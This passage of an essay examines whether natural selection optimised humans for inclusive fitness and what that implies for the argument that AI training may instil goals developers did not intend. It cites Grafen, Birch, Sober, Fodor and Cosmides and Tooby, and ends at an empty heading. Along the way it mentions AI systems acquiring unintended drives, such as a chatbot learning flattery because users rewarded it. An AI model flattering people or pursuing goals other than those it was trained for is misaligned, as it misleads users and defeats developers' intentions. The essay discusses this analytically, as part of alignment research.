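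Two definitions connect the halves. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some heritable score, real or hypothetical, can be expected to change in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some phenotype in the set once it was present. Grafen then proves four links:

1. If every individual behaves optimally, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
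2. If all individuals fall short of the optimum equally, there is potential for positive selection but no scope for selection.
3. If individuals differ in how much of the quantity they achieve, there is scope for selection, and the change in every gene frequency equals its covariance with that quantity.
4. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual behaves optimally.

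The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair and that all individuals face the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social interactions and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise.

The links come close to MAX-C, but a point with neither scope nor potential is not the same as a stable genetic equilibrium. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, gene frequencies are constant, but people still differ in fitness, so there is scope for selection in Grafen's sense. If everyone had exactly one sickle copy, everyone would have the best phenotype, so there would be neither scope nor potential. But a quarter of the next generation would be born with the disease, and another quarter would have no protection against malaria.

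Grafen himself has pointed out such cases. Birch at first concluded that the links do not support MAX-C, but later allowed a more sympathetic interpretation, on which Grafen defines equilibrium in an unusual way that makes MAX-C true. The links still do not establish MAX-D, because they do not show that real populations tend to reach such equilibria. They are equally compatible with a population that never settles, like bacteria that cycle between producing and losing a toxin.

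### Inclusive fitness as a standard of improvement

Grafen's results for social behaviour depend on the further assumption that costs and benefits simply add up. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, therefore separate two ideas that go back to the biologist William Hamilton. The first, Hamilton's rule, is that selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if and only if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between actor and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the actor. The bird that gave up one chick so that its sister could raise three more satisfies this rule. The second idea is that organisms evolve to maximise their inclusive fitness.

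Biologists can make Hamilton's rule true in every case by defining b and c as statistical averages over a whole population. But these averages usually change with gene frequencies, so they do not depend only on what one organism does. An organism cannot sensibly appear designed to maximise a quantity that is partly outside its control.

Inclusive fitness is a property of an individual only if two conditions hold. An organism's reproduction must be a sum of parts, each caused by one individual's behaviour, and the size of each part must depend on the actor's genes and not the recipient's. Alarm calls violate the second condition. An animal that calls reveals its position to the predator, so it benefits less from the calls of others. If a call gives a silent neighbour a benefit of B, it gives a neighbour that also calls a benefit of only B − D.

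Birch (2019) explains in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* why small mutations largely remove this problem. Suppose that most animals call with probability q when they see a predator, and a mutant calls with probability q + δ. The extra calling reduces the mutant's fitness by δC. It raises an ordinary neighbour's fitness by δB, and that of a neighbour with the same mutation by δB − δ²D. If δ is 0.01, B is 0.5 and D is 0.3, the two benefits are 0.005 and 0.00497. Because the benefit hardly depends on the neighbour's genes, the mutation changes the mutant's inclusive fitness by about rδB − δC.

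Critics of inclusive fitness regard this restriction to small differences as an ad hoc way to save the theory. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent reasons to believe that small mutations build complex adaptations. Hamilton followed Fisher, who compared a mutation to a random turn of the focusing knob on a microscope. A tiny turn has about an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will probably overshoot. Later work has qualified Fisher's argument by showing that chance eliminates many mutations with small benefits, and that larger steps often help while a trait is still far from its best form.

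If adaptation proceeds by small steps, inclusive fitness is a single standard by which each step is an improvement. For example, a lineage of birds might evolve better foraging, then more generous help for sisters, and then a way of helping that takes less energy. The second change lowers a bird's personal fitness because the bird reproduces less, but all three changes raise inclusive fitness.

A standard of improvement does not ensure that any improvement occurs. Improvement can stop because of chance, interactions between genes, an environment that changes too fast, or a mutation rate that is too high or too low. Birch concludes that no mathematical proof could show that inclusive fitness optimisation ever happens in nature, so the question is empirical.

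### Maximisation trait by trait

Birch proposes that biologists give up the search for a universal principle and ask instead under what conditions selection reliably leads to the best feasible trait. These conditions would include who mates with whom, how often mutations arise and how flexible the underlying genetics are. Some traits seem close to optimal. If only special conditions can produce such traits, each one is evidence that those conditions held among the organism's ancestors, and researchers can look for independent signs that they did.

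Ecologists could keep their optimality models under this proposal. Gardner defends these models as a research method in which a biologist calculates what an ideally adapted animal would do and compares that with real animals. In his view, a poor match usually means that the model has left out something important about the animals' lives. Birch agrees that the method has produced many credible hypotheses, but he argues that a good match is not enough to know how a trait evolved unless someone has also checked that the genetics allowed selection to optimise it.

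The premise that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness can likewise be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that selection tended to favour heritable variants that raised inclusive fitness, which is reasonable for traits that evolved by small steps with roughly additive effects. The stronger reading is that human traits came close to maximising inclusive fitness in the conditions in which they evolved. This needs separate evidence for each trait, and it is false for malaria resistance in populations where the sickle-cell allele is common.

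The argument from evolution needs only the weaker meaning. But anyone who cites a particular human desire as a departure from fitness should also consider whether selection ever brought that desire close to an optimum. If it did not, the mismatch may come partly from incomplete optimisation, and not only from a well-optimised mind acquiring its own aim.

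## Fitness as one target or as a measure of many pressures

Suppose that selection did favour variants that raised inclusive fitness throughout human ancestry. Some critics of the argument from evolution still deny that fitness was the target. They regard it as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, and the traits themselves as the targets. Their case has four steps:

1. Selection acts on particular heritable traits in a particular environment.
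2. When the environment changes, selection may favour other traits, sometimes the opposite ones.
3. Fitness records how strongly the environment of the moment favours each trait.
4. Evolution therefore optimised humans for many different traits at different times, and not for fitness as such.

The critics conclude that nobody should have expected human minds to aim at fitness. They expect people to have the aims that were under selection, such as looking after their children, and most people still do. They are also mildly hopeful about AI, because engineers who train a program to classify pictures keep the criterion fixed, while evolution keeps changing what it selects for. The program should therefore be more likely to do what its training selected for.

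### Moths, bacteria and a breeder

A selection pressure is a feature of an environment that makes organisms with one heritable trait reproduce more than those with alternative traits. The peppered moth is the textbook case of a pressure that reversed. Most peppered moths in England were once pale, which made them hard for birds to see on pale bark. Factory smoke then blackened the trees around some cities, and dark moths became common there. When the air grew cleaner, pale moths became the majority again.

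Suppose that every moth has 300 offspring and that, on sooty trees, 1 per cent of a pale moth's offspring and 1.33 per cent of a dark moth's survive to breed. A pale moth's fitness is then 3 and a dark moth's is 4. If the two colours start out equally common and breed true, dark moths make up 88 per cent of the population after seven generations. If the trees then turn pale and the two fitnesses swap, the colours are equally common again after another seven generations. The fitter colour became more common in all fourteen generations, but it was dark for the first seven and pale for the last seven.

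Other members of the species can also be the part of the environment that changes. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their neighbours, along with an antidote that protects themselves, and both cost energy. Suppose that each costs a strain 5 per cent of its growth, and that the toxin halves the growth of unprotected neighbours. Every strain is then open to replacement by another:

| Common strain makes | Replacement makes | Growth of replacement | Growth of common strain |
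|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Toxin and antidote | 0.90 | 0.50 (near the toxin) |
| Toxin and antidote | Antidote only | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Antidote only | Neither | 1.00 | 0.95 |

After the third replacement, the cycle starts again. Selection favours making the toxin, then not making it, then making it again, without any change in climate or food.

The critics' most detailed example involves a breeder who keeps 100 peppered moths and wants light ones. A single gene with a light and a dark allele influences their colour, though other things affect it too. She lets a moth breed if it looks light enough to her:

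| Genotype | Moths | Share that breed | Number that breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two light alleles | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 |
| Two dark alleles | 16 | 50% | 8 |

At the start, 120 of the 200 alleles are light, a frequency of 0.60. The 80 moths that breed carry 108 light alleles out of 160, so the frequency in the next generation is 0.675. If the moths mate at random, about 84 per cent of that generation can pass her inspection (0.456 × 1 + 0.439 × 0.75 + 0.106 × 0.5), up from 80 per cent.

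The breeder cared only about lightness, but the moths' mean fitness has gone up. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, an average light allele leaves 45 copies and an average dark one 32.5. On the critics' view, these figures only measure how strongly she favours the light allele, and it would be odd to say she was optimising the moths for fitness. The equations would be the same if birds chose the moths instead.

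Suppose she now comes to prefer dark moths and swaps the percentages. The share allowed to breed drops immediately from 84 to 66 per cent, then rises to 70 in the next generation as the dark allele spreads. Selection raises mean fitness under both policies, although the second reverses the genetic change produced by the first.

Defenders of the comparison accept the arithmetic but think the breeder differs from the birds. The breeder could pick a colour at random, and her choice would determine which moths were fit. In the wild, the arbitrary factor is the state of the trees, and the favoured colour follows from it because well-hidden moths survive. Selection switched to dark moths when soot blackened the woods, whereas the breeder would go on choosing light moths even if someone painted her cage black. Since the favoured colour in the wild depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce,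 survival and reproduction seem closer to what selection optimises than any colour does.

This reply is a good answer to the suggestion that colour was the target, but instead of "reproduction" one could also say that selection favoured moths that matched the bark, moths that birds overlooked, or moths that stayed alive. Each description covers more cases than the one before it and gives less information about any of them. The disagreement is partly about which description to use.

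### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar choice of descriptions since the 1980s. Elliott Sober illustrated it in 1984 with a toy that sorts balls through holes. In a simplified version, a box with round holes contains round red marbles and square marbles of other colours. When a child shakes the box, only red marbles fall through. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* red marbles, because they are what comes out, but selection *for* roundness, because whether a marble falls through depends on its shape and not its colour.

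Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued in the London Review of Books in October 2007 that the theory of natural selection cannot support this distinction. If two traits always occur together, any process that keeps one also keeps the other. A human breeder can still tell us which trait she wanted. Researchers who bred silver foxes for tameness over forty years also got floppy ears and curly tails, but nobody thinks they were breeding for the ears. Natural selection has no mind, and so no intentions that could settle the question. In the Arctic, a white bear also matches its surroundings, and Fodor wrote "Search me" about which of the two traits selection favoured.

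His critics replied on the letters page that the distinction depends on causes and does not require a mind. Simon Blackburn pointed out that eyes contain proteins that add slightly to an animal's weight. Sight and the extra weight occur together, but only sight gives the advantage. Tim Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green. If the bears did as well as before, this would suggest that selection had favoured warm fur and that whiteness had only accompanied it. The experiment could not separate whiteness from matching the snow, but Lewens thought this did not matter, because the bears match the snow by being white. Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagined that all the paler bears happened to be born on a Thursday. Paler fur, better camouflage and the underlying DNA all helped the bears get more food and have more cubs, while being born on a Thursday did not. They argued that biologists need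 no finer distinction.

Fodor answered that scientists can carry out such tests but selection cannot: "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." In a reply to critics written for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, 2010), he and his co-author insisted that there is a fact about which trait causes reproduction and that researchers can discover it. They objected that selection responds only to correlations, and that two traits that always occur together are equally correlated with success. They also thought Sober's definition made the theory empty. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", explaining a trait by saying that selection favoured it is like explaining why John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor.

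The objection that explanations by natural selection are empty fails because they connect facts about different times. Pale fur helped some ancestral bears catch more seals, which explains why nearly all polar bears are white today. Fodor is right that selection cannot distinguish between traits that always occur together, but the theory requires only that some traits cause reproduction.

His point is more troubling for the critics' hopeful lesson about AI. An engineer who trains a program on mazes with red doors knows that she wants it to seek doors, not red things, but her knowledge does not affect the reward. Some defenders of the comparison therefore say that a process, even one with a fixed criterion, always selects for everything that coincides with that criterion in the situations that occur.

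### Many pressures in one currency

In Sober's terms, the moths near the factories underwent selection for dark colour, or for camouflage, but not for fitness. A trait is selected for if it causes survival and reproduction, and reproductive success is the effect of such traits rather than one of them. To this extent, the critics are right that the pressures act on particular traits.

Another of Sober's examples shows how much a fitness figure can leave out. A population has 100 animals of type A, which are prone to disease, and 100 of type B, which are easy prey. Disease kills 30 As and 10 Bs, while predators kill 10 As and 30 Bs, so 60 of each type survive. The types have equal fitness and neither becomes more common, even though disease selected against A and predation selected against B.

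Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, uses this case against philosophers who define natural selection by differences in fitness, because they would have to say that no selection is taking place. Jeler proposes defining it instead by traits that contribute causally to reproductive success. On this account, fitness is the net effect of all an organism's other traits.

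Something similar happens in real animals. Jeler cites Ulrika Candolin's laboratory study of *Sigara falleni*, a water insect whose males have a broad, claw-like segment on each front leg. When males competed for mates, a large body helped and large leg segments hindered. Big males tended to have big segments, so the two effects offset each other and Candolin found no net selection on segment size. When she tested the females' choices separately, large segments were an advantage. A biologist who saw only that males with large and small segments had equal mating success might have concluded that segment size made no difference.

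Such cases favour the critics' view that one number reflects many pressures. But pressures can cancel out only if they have a common unit. Twenty extra deaths from disease offset twenty extra deaths from predators because both reduce the number of animals left to breed. Disease, predators and choosy females are all sources of *selection* because they all affect fitness. Defenders of the comparison can therefore point to a quantity that is the same everywhere, even though the traits differ.

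Philosophers may not be able to settle by definition whether the pressures or the quantity is more basic. Lewens argues in *The natures of selection* that Sober himself sometimes identifies the force of selection with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties, and that the two are not always the same. Lewens sees no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness, and therefore no principled account of what selection is.

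### What the quantity counts

Even if reproduction is the common quantity, there is still a question about what has to be reproduced. Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment about replacing a child's DNA suggests that copies of a molecule are what matter. Some critics answer that this confuses two meanings of "gene". A gene can be a stretch of DNA, or the unit of inheritance that Gregor Mendel inferred from pea plants without knowing what it was made of. If selection favored copies of the molecule, animals should stockpile them, since a few spare copies of the genome in each cell would take very little energy or material. Instead, human red blood cells discard their nuclei, and the DNA in them, as they mature. An animal that filled its body with DNA but had no offspring would be an evolutionary failure.

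Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not mention DNA, which supports these critics. If the new machinery in the treated child passed on the family's traits, the family would still be reproducing in the sense that natural selection requires. The thought experiment shows that parents do not care about a molecule, without showing that they have abandoned what selection favoured.

Molecules do sometimes spread without helping the organism, however. Transposable elements, for example, are stretches of DNA that can multiply this way by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. The fruit-fly X chromosome that destroys rival sperm also spreads, at its carrier's expense. "Traits of the organism" is therefore too narrow a description of what selection acts on, and "heritable variants" is better because it covers these cases as well as coat colour.

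Others count the members of a whole species. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats the number of copies of the genes that define humans as something like evolution's utility function, and concludes that humans are an enormous success. A participant in the discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* likewise calls the fitness score of the species' set of genes the single most correct measure. But which species looks like evolution's favourite depends on how one weights them:

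| Weighting | Leading organisms |
|---|---|
| Number of individuals | *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium (about 10²⁸) |
| Mass | Plants, chiefly trees |
| Energy flow | Algae and grasses |
| Energy controlled, including fuel and electricity | Humans |

By the first measure, there are more than a billion billion *Pelagibacter* for every person. Someone who inferred evolution's goal from this row would think it was to produce tiny cells with few genes, or to produce wood if they used the second row instead.

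None of these weightings is a selection criterion. Fitness is a comparison between variants within a population, not between species. If a mild winter on the plumage island doubled the numbers of both kinds of bird, the population would grow without any selection between them. Human population growth over the past few centuries is mostly of this sort, since farming and medicine raised the numbers of people with all kinds of genes. It therefore cannot show that humans still serve the criterion that shaped them. The weighting problem doesn't weaken the argument from evolution, because that argument doesn't depend on humans being the most successful species.

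### Changing tactics in Go

A defender of the comparison replies more directly to the point about changing targets by arguing that the favoured traits can change while the criterion stays the same. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, learned partly by playing against versions of itself. Early in such training, a crude tactic may win many games because the opponents are weak. Once every version has learned the defence, the same tactic loses. Training first reinforces the tactic and then eliminates it, but the criterion is winning throughout. If fitness is not a target because the favoured traits keep changing, then by the same reasoning winning was not AlphaGo's target.

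The critics answer that the bacteria faced more than a change of tactics, because selection rewarded them first for making a toxin and later for not making it. In their view, the equivalent in Go would be a program rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again. AlphaGo's rewards, by contrast, always pushed it towards final positions in which it held more territory than its opponent.

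The defender replies that which positions win depends on the opponent's tactics, just as what it takes to survive depends on the hazards, and that having more territory corresponds to having more descendants. This seems right, since making a toxin corresponds to a move in the game rather than to its result. A strain that stops making the toxin when its neighbours are immune resembles a player who drops a tactic that no longer works. Being rewarded for losing would correspond to strains spreading because they left fewer descendants, which never happened.

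Go also shows why falling or stagnant mean fitness is poor evidence against a single criterion. A program that plays equally strong copies of itself wins half its games on average however much it improves, even though it is trained to win.

The critics have a point that AlphaGo received a more consistent training signal than animals do. A fixed rule determines whether a game of Go is won or lost, and AlphaGo's training used that result after every game. One part of the program estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and training corrected those estimates against actual outcomes. Both sides suspect that AlphaGo had many separate habits rather than one drive to win, but the critics stress that a consistent signal shaped them all. Animals get no regular signal of their reproductive success. They feel hunger, cold and pain, whose connection with reproduction varies from one way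 of life to another. A theorist can therefore treat fitness as a constant criterion even though the animals it shapes receive no constant signal.

### A criterion or a bookkeeping identity

"Reproduce" may be constant only because it has no content. The biologist Conrad Waddington called natural selection a tautology, arguing that the individuals that leave the most offspring are simply those that leave the most offspring. *Success is nonrandom* (2018) quotes him and replies that Waddington was right about survival but wrong about what "fittest" means.

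Whether fitness is one target or a measure of many pressures depends on which kind of fitness is meant. Abrams, in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012), distinguishes the figure that biologists calculate by counting offspring from the underlying tendency that the figure estimates. The calculated figure describes how a population is changing, so it cannot also cause that change, but the tendency can. In his example, the wind scatters the seeds of a plant that has two alleles for root structure. By chance, only seeds with two copies of one allele land on good soil one year, and only seeds with two copies of the other land there the next. The calculated fitnesses reverse, even though how well the roots suit the soil has not changed.

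If fitness is expected reproductive success, the claim that the fitter variant spreads can be false. For example, a single new mutant with a 1 per cent advantage usually fails to spread. So Waddington's objection applies only to the calculated figure.

This answer does not settle the breeder example. The breeder's light moths had higher expected success, and this made the light allele spread, but only because she liked light moths. To find out whether the criterion was reproduction or lightness, we need a case where one occurs without the other, as with the green round marble. Suppose that a mutation makes some moths mate before she inspects them. It will spread whatever colour they are, and the breeder will end up with moths that evade her. Reproduction therefore determined which alleles remained, and her preference for lightness mattered only as long as she controlled which moths reproduced.

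The criterion therefore does more than list past pressures. It rules out some outcomes, such as moths evolving to be conspicuous for the benefit of the birds that eat them. It also helps to explain why unrelated lineages arrive at similar solutions. In a joint letter to the London Review of Books in January 2008, Blackburn, Coyne, Kitcher, Lewens and the biologist Steven Rose gave the example of ichthyosaurs, sharks and dolphins, which share a body form although they descend from different ancestors. But the criterion "reproduce" predicts hardly anything without facts about the environment. It predicts a streamlined body only when combined with facts about water and swimming.

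"Reproduce" is thus one criterion described abstractly, and the bookkeeping identity concerns only the counts made afterwards. The two readings support different conclusions about AI. On the bookkeeping reading, the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness is empty, so people's indifference to fitness is no evidence that optimisation can miss its target. Predicting an AI system's behaviour would then mean listing the behaviours its training reinforced and expecting them to persist. The list could include behaviours the company did not intend, such as flattery if users rewarded a chatbot for it.

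On the criterion reading, human beings are an example of a mismatch. The same condition determined which variants remained throughout human ancestry, and it produced a creature that can state the condition but does not pursue it. The critics can accept this, but they object to the stronger inference that because humans departed so far from fitness, an AI system will probably depart beyond recognition from what its developers trained it for. That inference treats evolution as a long and steady effort to instil one specific aim, but the moths and bacteria show that the specific traits favoured by selection kept changing. The defender in the exchange about Go replies that the weaker conclusion is enough to support the worry about AI.

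The criterion reading also doesn't support the critics' hope that a fixed criterion will produce a system that pursues it. One could describe an animal's lineage as always having been selected for a single conditional rule, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm". Mountain hares, which change colour with the seasons, have such a rule. In principle, fitness could be spelled out as an immense list of these rules. Real organisms carry only a few, because each uses resources and the ones a lineage stops using decay. Selecting for fitness means favouring whatever limited set of rules works well enough in the conditions that actually arise, and there was no purer way to select for it. Similarly, any rule that gives the right labels in training will satisfy a picture classifier's criterion, even when the labels are fixed.

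## Specific drives, general drives and the missing concept of fitness

Natural selection gave humans a limited set of rules, which includes motives such as hunger, fear, lust and love of children, and an ability to work out how to satisfy them. It did not give most people a desire for inclusive fitness. Psychologists and AI researchers explain this in several ways, and only some of their explanations would apply to AI systems.

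### Adaptation-executers

In 1988 the primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the varied social systems within a species might all express one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides reject this view in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). They regard an organism as a collection of adaptations built by past selection. Apart from luck, it behaves adaptively today only because present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to those adaptations. They suspect that people are drawn to the view they reject because some psychological mechanisms really do seek goals, by comparing a represented state of the world with the actual one. Natural selection also involves feedback, so it is easy to assume that animals want whatever selection favours.

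Tooby and Cosmides later called such organisms "adaptation-executers", the term Yudkowsky borrowed. An animal that strove for fitness would drop a behaviour once it understood that the behaviour no longer led to descendants, while an adaptation-executer would carry on. For example, people who use reliable contraception still feel sexual jealousy, even though an affair is unlikely to produce a child.

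Executing adaptations is different from trying to maximise fitness, though some readers object that this distinction confuses how organisms behave with why. They argue that an organism might maximise its expected fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess computer tries to win by executing instructions. Its failures in strange surroundings would then be mistaken expectations. But a chess program such as Deep Blue calculates a value for the positions it could reach and picks the move with the best one, whereas a jealous husband calculates nothing about fitness. If even suicide counts as an attempt to maximise fitness on bad information, the description fits anything a person might do, so it is less useful for predicting the husband's behaviour than knowing that he is jealous.

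### Why a general learner could not pursue fitness

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that selection could not have built a mind that pursued fitness by general principles alone. Human ancestors faced many adaptive problems, meaning recurrent problems whose solution promoted reproduction, however indirectly. These included finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and detecting cheats. Different problems usually need different solutions, so specialised mechanisms tend to do better than a general one that has to compromise. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and it would not know which to do if it heard a single all-purpose call.

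Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a purely general learner would fail altogether. Learning by trial and error requires a standard of error, and they deny that any one standard tracks fitness in every area of life, because what counts as a mistake differs between choosing a mate and sharing food. Suppose such a learner somehow discovered that it should avoid sex with relatives. If it generalised this to avoiding relatives, it would stop helping them, which would also reduce its inclusive fitness.

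The effects of behaviour on fitness are also too small and too slow for one person to observe. A habit might raise the average number of surviving children from 2 to 2.02. If chance variation gives family size a variance of 2, an observer would need to compare about 40,000 people who have the habit with 40,000 who lack it to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Yet selection can spread a heritable habit with this 1 per cent advantage, because differences in lifetime reproduction accumulate over hundreds of generations.

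Nor could a child learn the right behaviour from its family. Hamilton's rule implies that a woman should help her full brother at a cost of one child to herself only if he gains more than two. But her brother's inclusive fitness rises if he gains more than half a child, and their mother's rises if he gains more than one. Selection should therefore have given her relatives a tendency to ask for more help than she ought to give:

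| Brother's gain, for a cost of 1 to his sister | Should she help, for her own inclusive fitness? | For their mother's? | For her brother's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last difficulty is the number of possibilities. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step can take ten billion forms, and a mind without any built-in sense of what is relevant would have to consider them all. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the human mind can contain general mechanisms, but only if specialised mechanisms or specialised information guide them.

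This explains why hunger and fear of snakes were more useful to an ancestor than a desire for fitness alone would have been. It is less clear that this supports the view that the mind is made of specialised mechanisms.

### A general reasoner with a library

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, points out that a mechanism that isn't confined to one kind of problem can still have inborn knowledge about particular problems. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments count only against general mechanisms that lack such knowledge. Samuels proposes a "library model", in which general reasoning draws on inborn specialised information, much as one reader can use books on many subjects. This reasoner could have inborn information about what counts as an error with relatives or with food, and even about Hamilton's rule. The information would also reduce the number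 of plans it had to consider.

Experiments have trouble separating the two pictures. In one well-known test, a child watches Sally put a marble in one place and leave. Anne then moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Autistic adolescents and adults often fail this test even if their general intelligence is normal, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs many other abilities, usually pass. A specialised mechanism for understanding minds, damaged in the first group and intact in the second, could explain these results, but Samuels replies that a damaged or intact body of knowledge would produce the same ones.

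The best evidence for a specialised mechanism may come from how people reason about cheats. Suppose a hotel has the rule "If a guest uses the pool, the guest has paid the fee", and four cards each describe one guest, with whether the guest swam on one side and whether the guest paid on the other. People are good at seeing that, to check the rule, they should turn over the cards marked "swam" and "did not pay". If the rule is reversed to "If a guest has paid the fee, the guest uses the pool", only a guest who paid and did not swim breaks it, so the cards to turn over are "paid" and "did not swim". Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, report that in experiments with rules switched this way, people overwhelmingly still look for cheats. They take this as a sign of special-purpose rules of inference, although they allow that some unknown general rule might explain it.

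Wheeler and Atkinson ask whether a general mechanism could have solved the problems that human ancestors faced, and whether it would have outcompeted its rivals. On the first question they cite Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms by combining a general-purpose planner with specialised information about its environment. Shakey worked, but very slowly. Later robots, built by Rodney Brooks and others from separate layers for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and exploring, coped much better with ordinary, changing surroundings. Wheeler and Atkinson treat this as some evidence that specialised mechanisms would have outcompeted general ones. That evidence is weak by now, since a single language model can write, program and solve mathematical problems. But such a model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a child who needs food cannot learn that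 way.

They also doubt that the distinction is always real. A crab's shell protects it against pincers and crushing. The shell is general-purpose if we count these as two problems, but special-purpose if we count them as one, "attack by predators". They see nothing in the biology that favours either description. Similarly, a capacity to understand other people is specialised compared with reasoning in general, but general compared with recognising anger in a face.

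The argument from evolution depends less on how many mechanisms there are than on what goals they serve. Samuels's library contains information, which can be true or false but does not motivate anyone to act. Someone who knew Hamilton's rule, for example, would still need a reason to care about her brother.

### Fixed motives and flexible means

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, supply this missing part. They agree that a blank slate could not have evolved, because it would have no problems to solve and no way to tell when it had solved one. In their account, evolved motives set the problems and leave the solutions open. A hungry child can cry for its parents, copy a sibling, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. None of these needs an inborn procedure, because the child can tell that something worked when its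 hunger ends. Hunger also rules out most of the ten billion plans, since they have nothing to do with food.

An animal with such motives can benefit from general intelligence, especially when it meets problems its ancestors never faced. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings and watched ravens try to get it. Some pulled up some of the string with the beak, held it under a foot and pulled again until they reached the meat. Each movement was familiar, but the sequence was new, and Heinrich thought the birds planned it rather than finding it by gradual trial and error. Chiappe and MacDonald also cite a comparison of bird groups in which those with relatively larger forebrains had more recorded feeding innovations. House sparrows, for example, had learned to open a bus station's doors by triggering the automatic sensor.

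They suggest that the unstable climate of the past two million years favoured this flexibility in human ancestors. The largest increases in brain size coincided with the largest swings in climate, though the timing alone does not rule out other causes.

If Chiappe and MacDonald are right, selection produced general competence without a matching general goal, as the 2022 versions of the argument from evolution require. A person can use the same reasoning to find food, impress a rival or prevent a pregnancy.

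### The missing concept of fitness

Selection might have made fitness itself one of the motives and left reasoning to find the means. Some critics of the comparison with AI reply that it had no opportunity to do so, because ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Genes do not contain a person's particular desires. They influence what the brain finds rewarding and how it learns, and desires form during life.
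2. A person can form a desire for something only if she can represent it in some way.
3. No ancestral human could represent inclusive fitness.
4. Suppose that some people had a reward system that would have made them value inclusive fitness if they had known about it. They would not have behaved any differently, so selection could not favour them for it.
5. When biologists finally formed the concept, human reward systems had adapted to other things. Only a remarkable coincidence would have made people want this new one.

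The critics compare evolution to someone who has to land a plane at an airport by adjusting the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. They conclude that the mismatch has a cause specific to evolution. An AI system that learns from human writing will probably have a concept of human values while training is still shaping its motives.

An obvious objection is that ancestral humans had concepts close to fitness, since they could think about their children, their descendants and their family's power. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the command to be fruitful and multiply. The critics accept this and argue that it supports their view, because people do tend to care more about children and family than about gene frequencies.

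The missing concept can explain why nobody was born wanting inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, but not why so few people want as many surviving descendants as possible. That idea is simple, and an ancestor who pursued it would have come fairly close to pursuing fitness. Cosmides and Tooby's explanation works better here. A wish for many great-grandchildren would hardly have helped an ancestor decide what to eat or whom to trust, and she would have died before learning whether her choices had worked. Hunger and love of her children gave her quicker guidance.

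The concept of fitness is also too new for selection to have made a desire for fitness common. Hamilton published his theory in 1964, between two and three human generations ago. Even if a heritable desire for fitness gave people a 10 per cent advantage, it would take about 72 generations, or 1,800 years, to spread from one person in a thousand to half the population.

The critics have therefore found a real difference between human evolution and AI training, but it supports only limited optimism. If a system already has a concept of what its developers want, training can motivate the system to pursue it, but human history does not show that this will happen. Our ancestors could think about having many descendants, yet selection mostly gave them motives to pursue other things.

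### Curiosity, altruism and smallpox

Human drives vary in how precisely they specify behaviour. Blinking is hardly a goal at all, because the behaviour and the aim are the same. Hunger allows many ways of getting food. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost no particular behaviour, so how people act on them depends on their knowledge and abilities.

Smallpox is an example. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease, and people often explained illness as a punishment from the gods. Then, within a couple of centuries, doctors learned to vaccinate, governments set up international health bodies, and smallpox disappeared. People still had their old curiosity, fear of death and concern for others, but they had learned new ways to act on them. An observer who judged them only by their behaviour might have thought that they had suddenly evolved a drive to eradicate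 diseases.

Defenders of the comparison with AI use general drives such as curiosity to argue that one cannot predict a system just by listing the behaviours that selection or training reinforced. Such a list works well for blinking, but a list of what curious people did 50,000 years ago, such as tasting unfamiliar plants, would not include launching rockets. If an AI system acquired similarly abstract drives, its behaviour could change sharply when it gained new abilities, even if its drives stayed the same. The defenders' worry requires only that such drives exist, so they think it makes little difference whether evolution had one criterion or many.

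The critics accept that behaviour can change in this way but deny that such change has taken people far from their original values. Modern readers can follow the motives of the characters in Gilgamesh and Homer. People settled remote Pacific islands long before anyone went to the moon. An ancient audience told about sorcerers who had abolished a terrible disease might ask why the sorcerers shared the cure with other tribes, but would understand why anyone wanted it. The critics expect that people would mostly be content if AI systems extended their drives to new conditions in the same way.

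A warrior who admired killing and enslaving his neighbours is a harder case, since he would probably despise office life. The critics reply that he wanted respect and love, that fighting was how people won them in his society, and that he might have learned other ways. This may be true, but it makes it hard to test the claim that human values have stayed the same. If any change in values can count as a new strategy for satisfying an older drive, no historical change could be evidence against the claim. Modern people also recognise the drives of Homer's characters because they share them, which does not show that those drives still promote the fitness they were selected for.

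### Birth control before modern contraception

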